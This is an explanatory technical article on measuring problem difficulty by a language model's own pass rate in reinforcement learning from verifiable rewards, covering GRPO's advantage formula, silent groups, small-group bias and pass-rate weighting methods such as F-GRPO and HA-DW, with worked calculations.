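# Measuring problem difficulty by the model's own pass rate in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

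## What does it mean to measure difficulty by the model's own pass rate?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published language model. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Tulu 3 replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether the answer is correct.

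Repeated attempts at a problem also show how hard it is for the model at that point in training. The problem is hard if two attempts in eight succeed and easy if all eight do. Many training methods now use the model's own success rate as their measure of difficulty, to decide which problems it trains on and how much each one counts.

### The training loop

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, breaks the cycle into stages, which run in this order:

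1. The trainer, meaning the software that runs the process, draws a batch of problems from a dataset.
2. The model writes a group of G complete attempts at each problem. These attempts are called rollouts. The model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
3. A program called the verifier checks each rollout and returns a reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
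4. The trainer compares each reward with the others in its group. The result is one number per rollout, the advantage.
5. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from the rest become less so. A cap limits how far one step can go.
6. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that made this kind of training famous, describes a run of 10,400 steps for the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts. The verifier compared final answers with a reference for mathematics and ran code against test cases for competition programming. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition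 for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### From eight attempts to an update

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that a fresh rollout from the current model earns a 1 from the verifier. Nobody can compute it exactly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every correct text the model might write. Instead, the trainer samples a group of G rollouts and, if k of them pass, estimates p as p-hat = k/G. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to p over many groups. The estimate from a single group can still be far from p, and with eight rollouts it can take only nine values. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, explicitly define difficulty as 1 − p, a definition that other papers often assume without stating.

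Most of the methods in this field build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, judges each attempt against the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group. (In DeepSeekMath the rewards still came from a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1 kept the formula and supplied it with a verifier's marks.) The advantage of rollout i, whose reward is r_i, is

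A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the problem is to count the primes below 100, and two of eight rollouts give the right answer, 25. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean, which is also p-hat, is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a shorter formula for the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct rollouts and G is the total. Here it gives √12/8 = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

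The eight advantages add up to zero, but each rare success carries three times the weight of each common failure. If six rollouts had passed, the correct ones would have received +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The pass rate therefore affects both the size of GRPO's update and how it is split among the rollouts, even when nobody sets out to use it. If all eight rollouts had the same result, every reward would equal the mean and the group would contribute nothing to the update.

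### A property of the problem and the model together

A pass rate depends on both the problem and the model attempting it. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took 15,470 mathematics problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve on every attempt and gave them to gpt-oss-120b under the same length limit. They classified the problems as never, sometimes or always solved, and 32.3% fell into a different class with the second model. Some of those would probably have changed class even if the same model had tried them again, because results can vary between small sets of attempts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) makes this point about prompts near a threshold.

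In the same experiment, Lu and colleagues also raised the length limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the share of problems it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Sampling noise cannot easily explain this drop. For roughly two thirds of the problems that had seemed impossible, the model had needed more tokens. Lu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is a joint property of the problem, the model and the length limit. A pass rate therefore means little unless the model and length limit are reported with it.

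A problem's difficulty, measured this way, also changes as the model trains. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At 14 checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training), they measured pass rates on the same 1,495 problems, with 32 rollouts each. The average rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Of the 270 problems that began in a middle band, with pass rates from 0.375 to 0.625, only 56 were in that band at the end, so a list of medium problems made before training would have become outdated. The order of the problems from easy to hard held up fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish (1 would mean an identical order), so a ranking made before training would still have been usable.

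Measuring difficulty by the model's own pass rate is self-referential. The pass rates at one step determine, through weighting or selection, how the parameters change, and the changed parameters produce the pass rates at the next step. Training therefore changes the same model that is used to measure difficulty.

Measuring difficulty this way is only partly circular. The pass rate depends on the model, but a reference answer or test suite determines whether each attempt is correct. Some methods are more circular because they also drop this external check and use the model's own attempts to decide what counts as correct.

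In practice, a pass rate for the "current" model may come from a slightly older one. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, one per update, so the last portion came from a model 15 updates old. Delays of that size are routine, but longer ones do more harm. *DARE* (2026), which compared several ways of estimating difficulty during a GRPO run, reports that the errors of all the existing methods began to grow after roughly 40 steps. Repeated sampling from the current model avoids this problem but adds computation. In the tests of *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026), it gave the most accurate estimates but took some 45 to 48 extra hours, while estimates made once before training quickly went out of date.

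### Fixed measures of difficulty

There are older ways to measure how hard a problem is. A textbook assigns it to a school grade. A competition publishes the share of entrants who solved it, and DeepSeek-R1 similarly uses the average score of human AIME participants as its yardstick. A dataset may also include another model's success rate on each problem. Bay and Yearick, for example, work with Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems with solve rates precomputed from logged rollouts. Such a rate still depends on the model and length limit in all the ways described above, but like a school grade, it has the advantage of staying fixed while the model trains.

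A fixed label can't show whether a given model can still learn from a problem. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from widely used training sets and gave gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each. It never solved 6.3% of them, had mixed results on 12.2%, and solved the rest every time. Under GRPO, this model could learn nothing more from most of these problems, and no grade level or human solve rate would have revealed that. A measure relative to the model is therefore the natural way to choose problems for the current stage of training. But the trainer needs a fixed measure to judge whether the problems have really become harder over a run, or whether the model has really improved.

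Item response theory, a body of statistics developed for human examinations, offers a way to have both. It splits the chance of success into a part that belongs to the test-taker and a part that belongs to the question. In its simplest form

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a is ability and b is the hardness of the question. If b stays at 0 while a rises from −1 to +1, p climbs from 0.27 to 0.73, though the question has not changed at all. *FADE* (2026) applies a richer version during training, with fixed hardness for each problem and several skills that change quickly. The several skills are there for a reason. With a single ability, all pass rates would rise together and the order of problems would never change. The 0.81 that Li and colleagues found is high enough to make the simple picture a decent approximation, but it falls short of 1, and noise in the estimates probably accounts for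 only some of the gap.

### The idea before language models

People often trace the idea of training at intermediate difficulty to Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, described the zone in the early 1930s as the tasks that a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help. The comparison is imperfect because a pass rate measures how often the model succeeds without help.

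Designers of machine learning systems long decided by hand what counted as easy and hard. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) instead used the learner's own success rate. Their learner was a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach positions in a maze. After each round of training, they computed how often the robot had reached each goal, and called a goal one of intermediate difficulty if the success rate was between 0.1 and 0.9. They then trained a second network to generate more goals of that kind, and repeated the cycle with the improved robot. This cycle already had all the parts of the modern loop. They report basically the same results for any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75.

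The same year, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, let one half of a learner set tasks for the other. "Alice" performs some actions, and "Bob" must then undo or repeat them. Bob loses reward for every unit of time he takes. Alice earns reward in proportion to max(0, t_B − t_A), the amount by which Bob's time exceeds her own, so she does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. This scheme measures difficulty by time rather than pass rate, but the task-setter's reward already depends on the solver's performance. Sukhbaatar and colleagues called this "self-regulating feedback". They also responded to an objection from Held and others that the scheme was inherently unstable, replying that the argument assumes a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they thought unlikely in practice.

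The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats intermediate difficulty as a standard proxy for the actual goal, long-term improvement, but warns that randomness in the environment can distort the measure.

Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2025. GRPO and its relatives already drew many rollouts per problem, so each group gave a rough pass rate without extra sampling. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantity from research on simulated robots called learnability, which is the variance of success, p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts pass and is zero when all or none do. For the primes problem, the estimate is the 0.1875 that appeared under the square root. *LILO* also lists several similar methods from that year. The training recipe DAPO dropped groups in which all or none of the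 attempts passed, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 sampled problems in proportion to 1 − p-hat, and Meta's Llama 4 combined a filter like DAPO's with progressively harder questions.

### Three uses of the pass rate

Researchers have since found many more uses for the pass rate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* lists methods that use it to replay, filter, route or reweight problems. Nearly all of these methods do one of three things.

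Some methods change how much a problem counts after the model has attempted it. Plyusov and colleagues multiply each advantage by (1 − p-hat)^γ, where p-hat is the group's observed pass rate and γ is a setting the trainer chooses. With γ = 1, a group with two successes in eight keeps three quarters of its update, and a group with six keeps one quarter. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also implicitly weights problems by pass rate.

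Other methods decide which problems the model trains on, and in what order. At each step, LILO draws a pool of candidates, usually four times as large as the batch it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest estimated learnability. A mistake does more harm in selection than in weighting, because a rejected problem produces no update.

The most ambitious methods also have a model write the problems, and reward it according to how often a solver, sometimes the same model in another role, gets them right. The pass rate then affects which problems are written as well as which are selected.

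## How does the pass rate set the size of each update?

With right-or-wrong rewards, the weight that GRPO's advantage formula gives each problem depends only on the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity, and it can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The group-standard-deviation identity

Each rollout i has a score, s_i, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that rollout more probable. (In calculus terms, it is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability.) GRPO multiplies each score by the rollout's advantage and averages over the group:

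update = (1/G) × Σ A_i s_i

This leaves out the cap on step size, which has no effect on the first update after sampling.

Since every reward is 0 or 1, a group contains only two different advantages. Suppose k of the G rollouts are correct, and write σ for the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. The mean reward is k/G, so

advantage of each correct rollout = (1 − k/G)/σ = (G − k)/(Gσ)

advantage of each wrong rollout = (0 − k/G)/σ = −k/(Gσ)

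Now let S₊ be the mean score of the correct rollouts and S₋ the mean score of the wrong ones. The k correct rollouts together add k(G − k)/(Gσ) × S₊ to the sum, and the G − k wrong ones subtract k(G − k)/(Gσ) × S₋. Dividing by G turns both coefficients into k(G − k)/(G²σ). But k(G − k)/G² is σ², so each coefficient is just σ:

update = σ × (S₊ − S₋)

The primes problem, with two correct answers in eight, confirms this. The correct rollouts contribute 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.433 and the wrong ones contribute 6 × 0.577/8 = 0.433. Both equal the group's standard deviation, σ. The update moves the model toward its average correct attempt and away from its average wrong one, and σ determines the strength of that move.

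The formula was published before it was given its name. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) includes the same expression and credits it to earlier work. Bay and Yearick mainly add an analysis of what the formula implies for the small groups that trainers use in practice.

They also describe σ as the length of the update, which is slightly too strong because the length of S₊ − S₋ also varies. When only one rollout is correct, S₊ is a single score instead of an average, and the extra noise makes the difference longer. If all the scores had equal length and pointed in unrelated directions, this variation would exactly cancel the effect of σ, and every mixed group would give an update of the same length. So σ is a better guide to the average update over many groups than to the length of any single update.

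### Dividing, not dividing, and discarding

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which also subtracts the mean but does not divide by σ. Each advantage is then σ times its GRPO value, so the update becomes σ² × (S₊ − S₋). DAPO keeps GRPO's division but discards groups in which σ is zero and samples other problems to replace them.

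For a group of eight, GRPO's advantages and the multipliers of the two methods are:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | GRPO's multiplier, σ | Dr. GRPO's multiplier, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
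| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups but doesn't reverse it. A group with seven correct answers and one wrong one has a multiplier of 0.33, against 0.50 for an even split. Without the division, the two multipliers would be 0.11 and 0.25. People often describe the division as a flaw that lets lopsided groups dominate. Verma, for instance, writes that GRPO's formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". That is true of single rollouts, since the lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, far larger in magnitude than any in an even group. But the seven correct answers get only 0.38 each, and the group's multiplier is still smaller than an even group's.

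### Why GRPO climbs an arcsine curve

Dr. GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average pass rate, while GRPO does so on a different quantity. The difference is clearest in very large groups, where the fraction of correct answers, k/G, converges to the pass rate p.

Let ∇p be the gradient of the pass rate, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. In a very large group S₊ approaches ∇p/p and S₋ approaches −∇p/(1 − p). Their difference therefore approaches ∇p/(p(1 − p)). Dr. GRPO multiplies this by σ², which approaches p(1 − p), and is left with ∇p. GRPO multiplies it by σ, the square root of that, and is left with

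∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO's update is gradient ascent on that function, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed. Statisticians have long applied the same function to success rates because it makes the sampling noise about equal at every p.

Both functions keep rising until p reaches 1, so both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem. They differ in how much weight they give the same improvement at different pass rates. Dr. GRPO's objective rises by 0.05 whether p goes from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.50 to 0.55, while GRPO's rises by 0.19 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Liu, Chen and colleagues named this extra weight on very hard and very easy problems "question-level difficulty bias" and removed the division to eliminate it.

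The slope of the arcsine curve is the weight GRPO gives to each point of pass rate gained, and it is largest near p = 0 and p = 1. GRPO's multiplier, which reflects how strongly a problem changes the model's parameters, is still largest at p = 1/2, because a given change in the parameters moves the pass rate very little near 0 and 1. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the pass rate through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the form used in item response theory. A small change in θ then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.0475 at p = 0.05 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. Multiplying these factors by GRPO's weights at the same points, 4.59 and 2, gives update sizes of 4.59 × 0.0475 = 0.22 and 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. The corresponding sizes for Dr. GRPO are 0.0475 and 0.25.

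In a model with one parameter, the update from a problem with a 5% pass rate is 44% as large as the update from one with a 50% pass rate under GRPO, and 19% as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO gives relatively more weight to problems with very low or very high pass rates than Dr. GRPO does, but under both methods problems with medium pass rates produce the largest updates. The pattern probably carries over to language models, which have far more parameters. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model with one correct answer per problem that the length of ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate p, is at most a constant times p(1 − p).

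In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) use "difficulty bias" for the opposite complaint, that GRPO gives too little weight to problems with very high or very low pass rates. Dr. GRPO gives these problems even less. Li, Lin and colleagues think each problem's contrast between right and wrong attempts should count equally, whatever its pass rate. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, they argue, training should take full advantage of that success. Both groups agree on the mathematics, but Liu, Chen and colleagues want every point of pass rate, rather than every problem, to count equally.

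### Silent groups

A group with σ = 0 is silent, meaning that it gives no update under GRPO or Dr. GRPO. The chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where the first term is the chance that every rollout passes and the second the chance that every rollout fails. With G = 8, it is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 66% at p = 0.05.

An average pass rate can hide how many groups are silent. If half the problems in a dataset have a pass rate of 0.1 and half have 0.9, 43% of groups of eight will be silent, even though the average of 0.5 suggests almost none will be. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that variation between problems always raises the silent share above what the average suggests. In the paper's logs of a model training on GSM8K with groups of four, 69% of groups were silent.

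Bay and Yearick calculated the share of groups in Big-Math that would give no learning signal because every attempt passed or every attempt failed. They used solve rates from 64 attempts per problem by the model Llama-3.1-8B. The share was 44% for groups of 8 and still 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the logged attempts gave 43%, close to the calculated share. Llama passed or failed all 64 attempts on 11.2% of the problems, and Bay and Yearick count these as giving no signal at any group size. That figure is probably too high, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has about an even chance of 64 straight failures, and a larger group might include a success.

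DAPO replaces groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, since they produce no update, but this requires more sampling. Keeping only mixed groups also biases their advantages, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by σ does not remove the bias. Nie and colleagues instead give every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so that unanimous groups still produce an update. With groups of four on GSM8K, this reached 73.8% accuracy over seven runs, against 28.4% for a method that subtracts the group mean. The gap may well be much smaller with groups of 16, which are less often unanimous.

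### How large a group needs to be

Small groups also weaken the update in a second way. Averaged over many groups, σ comes out lower than √(p(1 − p)), the value for a very large group. Bay and Yearick show that a group of size G delivers roughly this fraction of the large-group update:

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

To come within a fraction ε of the full value, the trainer therefore needs

G ≥ 1/(8εp(1 − p))

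For a shortfall of 5%, this group-size law gives 10 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 53 at p = 0.05, while the exact requirements are 11 and 69. The law is less accurate for the harder problem because it does not fully account for silent groups. At the common group size of eight, the update reaches 93% of its large-group value when p = 0.5, but only 54% when p = 0.05.

Bay and Yearick conclude that a uniform group size gives too many rollouts to medium problems and too few to extreme ones. That follows if the aim is to reproduce the large-group update for each problem, but not if it is to get the most out of a fixed number of rollouts. Using 72 rollouts on one problem with a 5% pass rate yields about 95% of one large-group update. Using eight on each of nine such problems yields 9 × 54%, or nearly five large-group updates in total. The law describes how far a small group departs from GRPO's arcsine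 objective, but that departure may not matter to a trainer with plenty of hard problems.

### How much the division matters

The shortfall in small groups also weakens the difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would supply 13.9% of the total update on Big-Math under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. Medium problems, with pass rates from 0.4 to 0.6, would supply 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO. But in a simulation with groups of eight, the extreme problems supplied 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO. Most of the bias disappeared because groups on extreme problems so often produced no update.

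That simulation used 6,000 artificial problems, each with a single parameter that set its pass rate. The starting rates followed the distribution in Big-Math. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO had raised it to 0.88. DAPO was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The result shows that the formulas describe training over many steps as well as single updates. It is weak evidence about language models, because training on one artificial problem did not change the pass rates of the others, whereas in a real model it does. GRPO's multiplier is also at least twice Dr. GRPO's in every mixed group, so at an equal learning rate part of its lead would come from taking bigger steps.

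In language models the division seems to make little difference. The experiments that introduced Dr. GRPO can't settle the matter, since the method also removes a division by response length, and the main benefit its designers reported was shorter wrong answers. Later tests come closer to isolating the effect:

- Ge and colleagues found that dividing helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly in the middle of training, when σ differed most between problems. At 7 billion parameters they could not tell the methods apart statistically. They explain the benefit as an automatic step size: problems with a small σ lie on a flatter part of the objective, where larger steps are safe.
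- Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on four sciences and tool use. GRPO averaged 65.8% with the division and 64.6% without it. The division helped in chemistry, biology and tool use and hurt in physics and materials science.
- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method, a gap no larger than the difference between the two runs.

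Removing the multiplier altogether may matter more. When Li, Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with equal weight on every mixed problem, the share of problems it always solved rose faster than under GRPO, and the share it never solved was lower. But they measured this on the training problems. The large gains they report on separate benchmarks come from a method that also changes how GRPO limits its steps.

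All of this applies to right-or-wrong rewards. With graded rewards, σ no longer depends only on the pass rate, and dividing by it can change which answer earns the most. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a model to forecast events and rewards it for accurate probabilities, found that dividing by σ made the model's probabilities too extreme, though its top choices stayed about as accurate.

### Weights on top: F-GRPO

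Some training methods add an extra weight to each update. Plyusov and colleagues do this in F-GRPO because a group of eight attempts may include only some of a problem's correct solutions. The update makes the correct solutions in the group more probable, and correct solutions outside it can lose probability even while the overall pass rate rises.

Let τ be the probability of the rare correct solutions. The chance that a group is mixed, and so produces an update, but contains none of them is

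(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.5 and produces a rare correct solution with probability τ = 0.05, the chance that a group of G samples triggers an update but contains no rare solution is 45% at G = 2, 66% at G = 8 and 19% at G = 32. Very small groups do little harm because they often produce no update, and large groups usually include a rare solution. The risk is highest at the sizes in between, which most trainers have the compute to run.

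F-GRPO's weight, (1 − p-hat)^γ, shrinks the updates from groups with many successes, which mostly reinforce solutions the model already finds easily. The total multiplier becomes (1 − p-hat)^γ × σ, which moves the peak from p-hat = 1/2 to p-hat = 1/(2(1 + γ)). The peak is at 1/3 for γ = 0.5 and 1/4 for γ = 1. A group in which every attempt fails still contributes nothing, because its σ is zero.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues had already analyzed the case γ = 1 and shown that the update performs gradient ascent on arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is the standard deviation of the pass/fail reward, so the weight adds a bonus for problems whose outcome is still uncertain. They also found this weighting effectively equivalent to the sampling rule of Kimi k1.5, which draws problems in proportion to 1 − p-hat. Drawing a problem half as often has much the same average effect as halving its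 weight, but it also saves rollouts.

Plyusov and colleagues measured the effect with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight attempts per problem. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the weight raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6% and pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%. This matched the pass@256 of plain GRPO with groups of 32, using a quarter as many attempts per problem. Across three models and three training methods, pass@256 in mathematics rose by 3.9 points on average, and pass@1 never fell.

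Much of the gain in mathematics may come from slower training. When Plyusov and colleagues kept plain GRPO and lowered its learning rate to match the weight's average effect, pass@256 reached 69.2%, which was most of F-GRPO's gain over plain GRPO. The untrained model already had a pass@256 of 70.5%, so the weight mainly prevented a decline. The weight did more outside mathematics, where pass@256 was 55.9% for GRPO, 57.9% at the lower learning rate and 63.3% for F-GRPO. Differential smoothing, a rival method, scored higher on pass@256 in both areas but slightly lower on pass@1.

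The loss of rare solutions can't be the whole explanation either. In a maze task where each problem had exactly one accepted answer, F-GRPO did better than GRPO at every group size tested. There were no alternative solutions to preserve, so the benefit must have come from changing how much weight each problem gets in the update.

### Pass-rate-weighted self-distillation

Methods that do not compare attempts within a group, such as self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), lack GRPO's built-in weighting by pass rate. In SDPO, the trainer shows the same model extra information after an attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution, and has it predict each token of the attempt again. The model then learns to make those better-informed predictions without the extra information. This gives guidance on every token, but the strength of that guidance hardly depends on the pass rate.

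Liu, Cao and colleagues restore the weight by multiplying each problem's loss by √(p-hat(1 − p-hat)), which equals σ. They then rescale the weights to average 1 across the mixed groups. The weights take almost no extra compute because the rollouts already exist. On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over the four sciences and tool use rose from 71.6% to 74.8%, and majority-vote accuracy over 16 answers rose from 72.6% to 76.9%. On OLMo-3-7B, the gains were 1.8 and 3.0 points. Some of the test sets are small (biology has 50 questions), so the results for single subjects are uncertain.

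Accuracy depended on the shape of the weight. With p-hat(1 − p-hat), which is Dr. GRPO's multiplier, it was 71.3%, no better than with no weight. A cutoff that kept only problems with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 gave 70.7%. Liu, Cao and colleagues argue for the square root on theoretical grounds, but their argument assumes that GRPO's own weighting is ideal, so the support for the square root comes mainly from these experiments. Their results fit poorly with *DisCO*, where removing the same factor from GRPO appeared to speed up training.

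Accuracy was lowest, at 68.2%, when the trainer computed the p-hat(1 − p-hat) weights once before training and never updated them. This was about three points below both the unweighted method and the same formula recomputed at every step. The frozen and recomputed versions scaled their weights differently, which may explain part of the gap, but the frozen weights also went out of date as the model improved.

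## How well can a few attempts measure the pass rate?

Weighting methods compute p-hat from a handful of rollouts and then use it as if it were p. The typical distance between the two is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/G)

With eight rollouts per problem, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is 0.18 for a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 and 0.11 for one with a true pass rate of 0.1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. More rollouts do not correct for a verifier that marks answers wrongly.

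Errors of this size matter most when a trainer uses p-hat to accept or reject problems. Suppose a difficulty filter, a rule that keeps only problems in a chosen range, accepts estimates from 0.2 to 0.8. With eight rollouts, that means two to six successes. The filter has a 7% chance of wrongly rejecting a problem with p = 0.5 and a 19% chance of wrongly accepting one with p = 0.1. It is unreliable near the edge of the range, where it has a 37% chance of rejecting a problem with p = 0.25.

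The damage also depends on the mix of problems in the pool. If the pool has ten problems with p = 0.1 for every one with p = 0.5, two thirds of the problems that get through the filter will be the hard ones it was meant to keep out.

Sampling error can also make pass rates look more changeable than they are. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 problems through a training run and found that the pass rates of 53% of them reversed direction at least once, counting only changes of 0.125 or more between checkpoints. But each measurement used 32 rollouts, and at p = 0.5 the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 0.125 even if the model has not changed. When they counted only changes of 0.25 or more, the share fell to 5%.

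### The bias in mixed groups

Over all groups, the errors in p-hat average out to zero. But the model learns only from mixed groups, and there the errors do not cancel. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proves that the average p-hat in mixed groups is too high when p is below 1/2 and too low when p is above it. The average is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The denominator is the chance that a group is mixed. The numerator is the overall average minus the part that comes from groups in which every rollout passes.

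If the true pass rate p is 0.05 and each group has G = 8 rollouts, all eight fail 66% of the time. Those groups have a p-hat of 0 and drop out. The lowest possible estimate from a remaining group is 1/8 = 0.125, which is 2.5 times the true rate, and the average over the remaining groups is 0.05/0.337 = 0.149. Including the dropped groups as zeros brings the average back to 0.337 × 0.149 = 0.05.

| True pass rate | Share of groups of eight that are mixed | Average p-hat in mixed groups |
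|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.149 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 0.176 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.278 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 0.722 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 0.851 |

The group mean is also the baseline for the advantages, so the error carries over to them. Without the division by σ, a correct rollout on a problem with pass rate p = 0.05 should have an advantage of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. In groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts, it averages 0.83 instead. The paper concludes that training gives too little weight to rare successes on hard problems and, by symmetry, penalizes rare failures on easy problems too lightly.

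The shortfall is real, but dropping the silent groups is not what causes it. The paper's formula for the average advantage of a correct rollout in a mixed group is

(1 − p) × (G − 1)/G ÷ (1 − p^(G−1))

For a hard problem the last factor is almost 1, because a single success guarantees that the group is not all wrong, which leaves (G − 1)/G, or 7/8. This factor applies at every pass rate, because each rollout is part of the mean it is compared with. Dropping silent groups mainly distorts the average for the more common outcome, here failure. A failure on the same hard problem gets −0.145 on average, when it should get −0.05.

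The bias also doesn't make the overall update too small for hard problems. Under Dr. GRPO, silent groups add nothing to the update, and the average over all groups is still 7/8 of the gradient of the pass rate, whether the problem is hard or easy. At p = 0.05, only about a third of groups are mixed, but their average update is about three times the average over all groups. The bias does more harm when mixed groups are used to record difficulty, because a log that left out silent groups would list this problem's pass rate as 0.149 instead of 0.05.

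Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct the underestimate. At p = 0.05, the normalized advantage of a correct rollout should be √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36, but a group of eight can give at most √7 = 2.65 and gives 2.35 on average. This average is 54% of the target, and a group of eight also produces 54% of GRPO's large-group update. The paper shows that the normalized estimate for correct rollouts stays too low even when p is somewhat above 1/2.

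### A correction: HA-DW

The same paper proposes a remedy called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps one running number, C, for the model's overall success rate, and after each batch moves C toward the share of rollouts that passed. It then multiplies each advantage by

λ × e^(±|p-hat − C|)

where λ is a constant. The sign is plus for successes on problems harder than C and for failures on problems easier than C, and minus for everything else. If C is 0.6 and one rollout in eight passes, the exponential multiplies the success by 1.61 and each failure by 0.62.

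With eight attempts per problem, adding HA-DW to GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7% to 27.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HA-DW tends to lengthen the model's answers, but with an equal budget of generated tokens it still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy by 1.5 points.

HA-DW seems to help, but probably not because it corrects the bias. Doubling the group size to 16 removes more than half of the bias at p = 0.05, yet it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average only to 47.0%. According to the theorem, the bias is zero at 0.5, but fixing C at 0.5 gave 47.8%, no better than fixing it at 0.4 (48.1%) or 0.6 (48.0%). A simpler explanation is that extra weight on rare successes is useful in itself, as F-GRPO's results also suggest.

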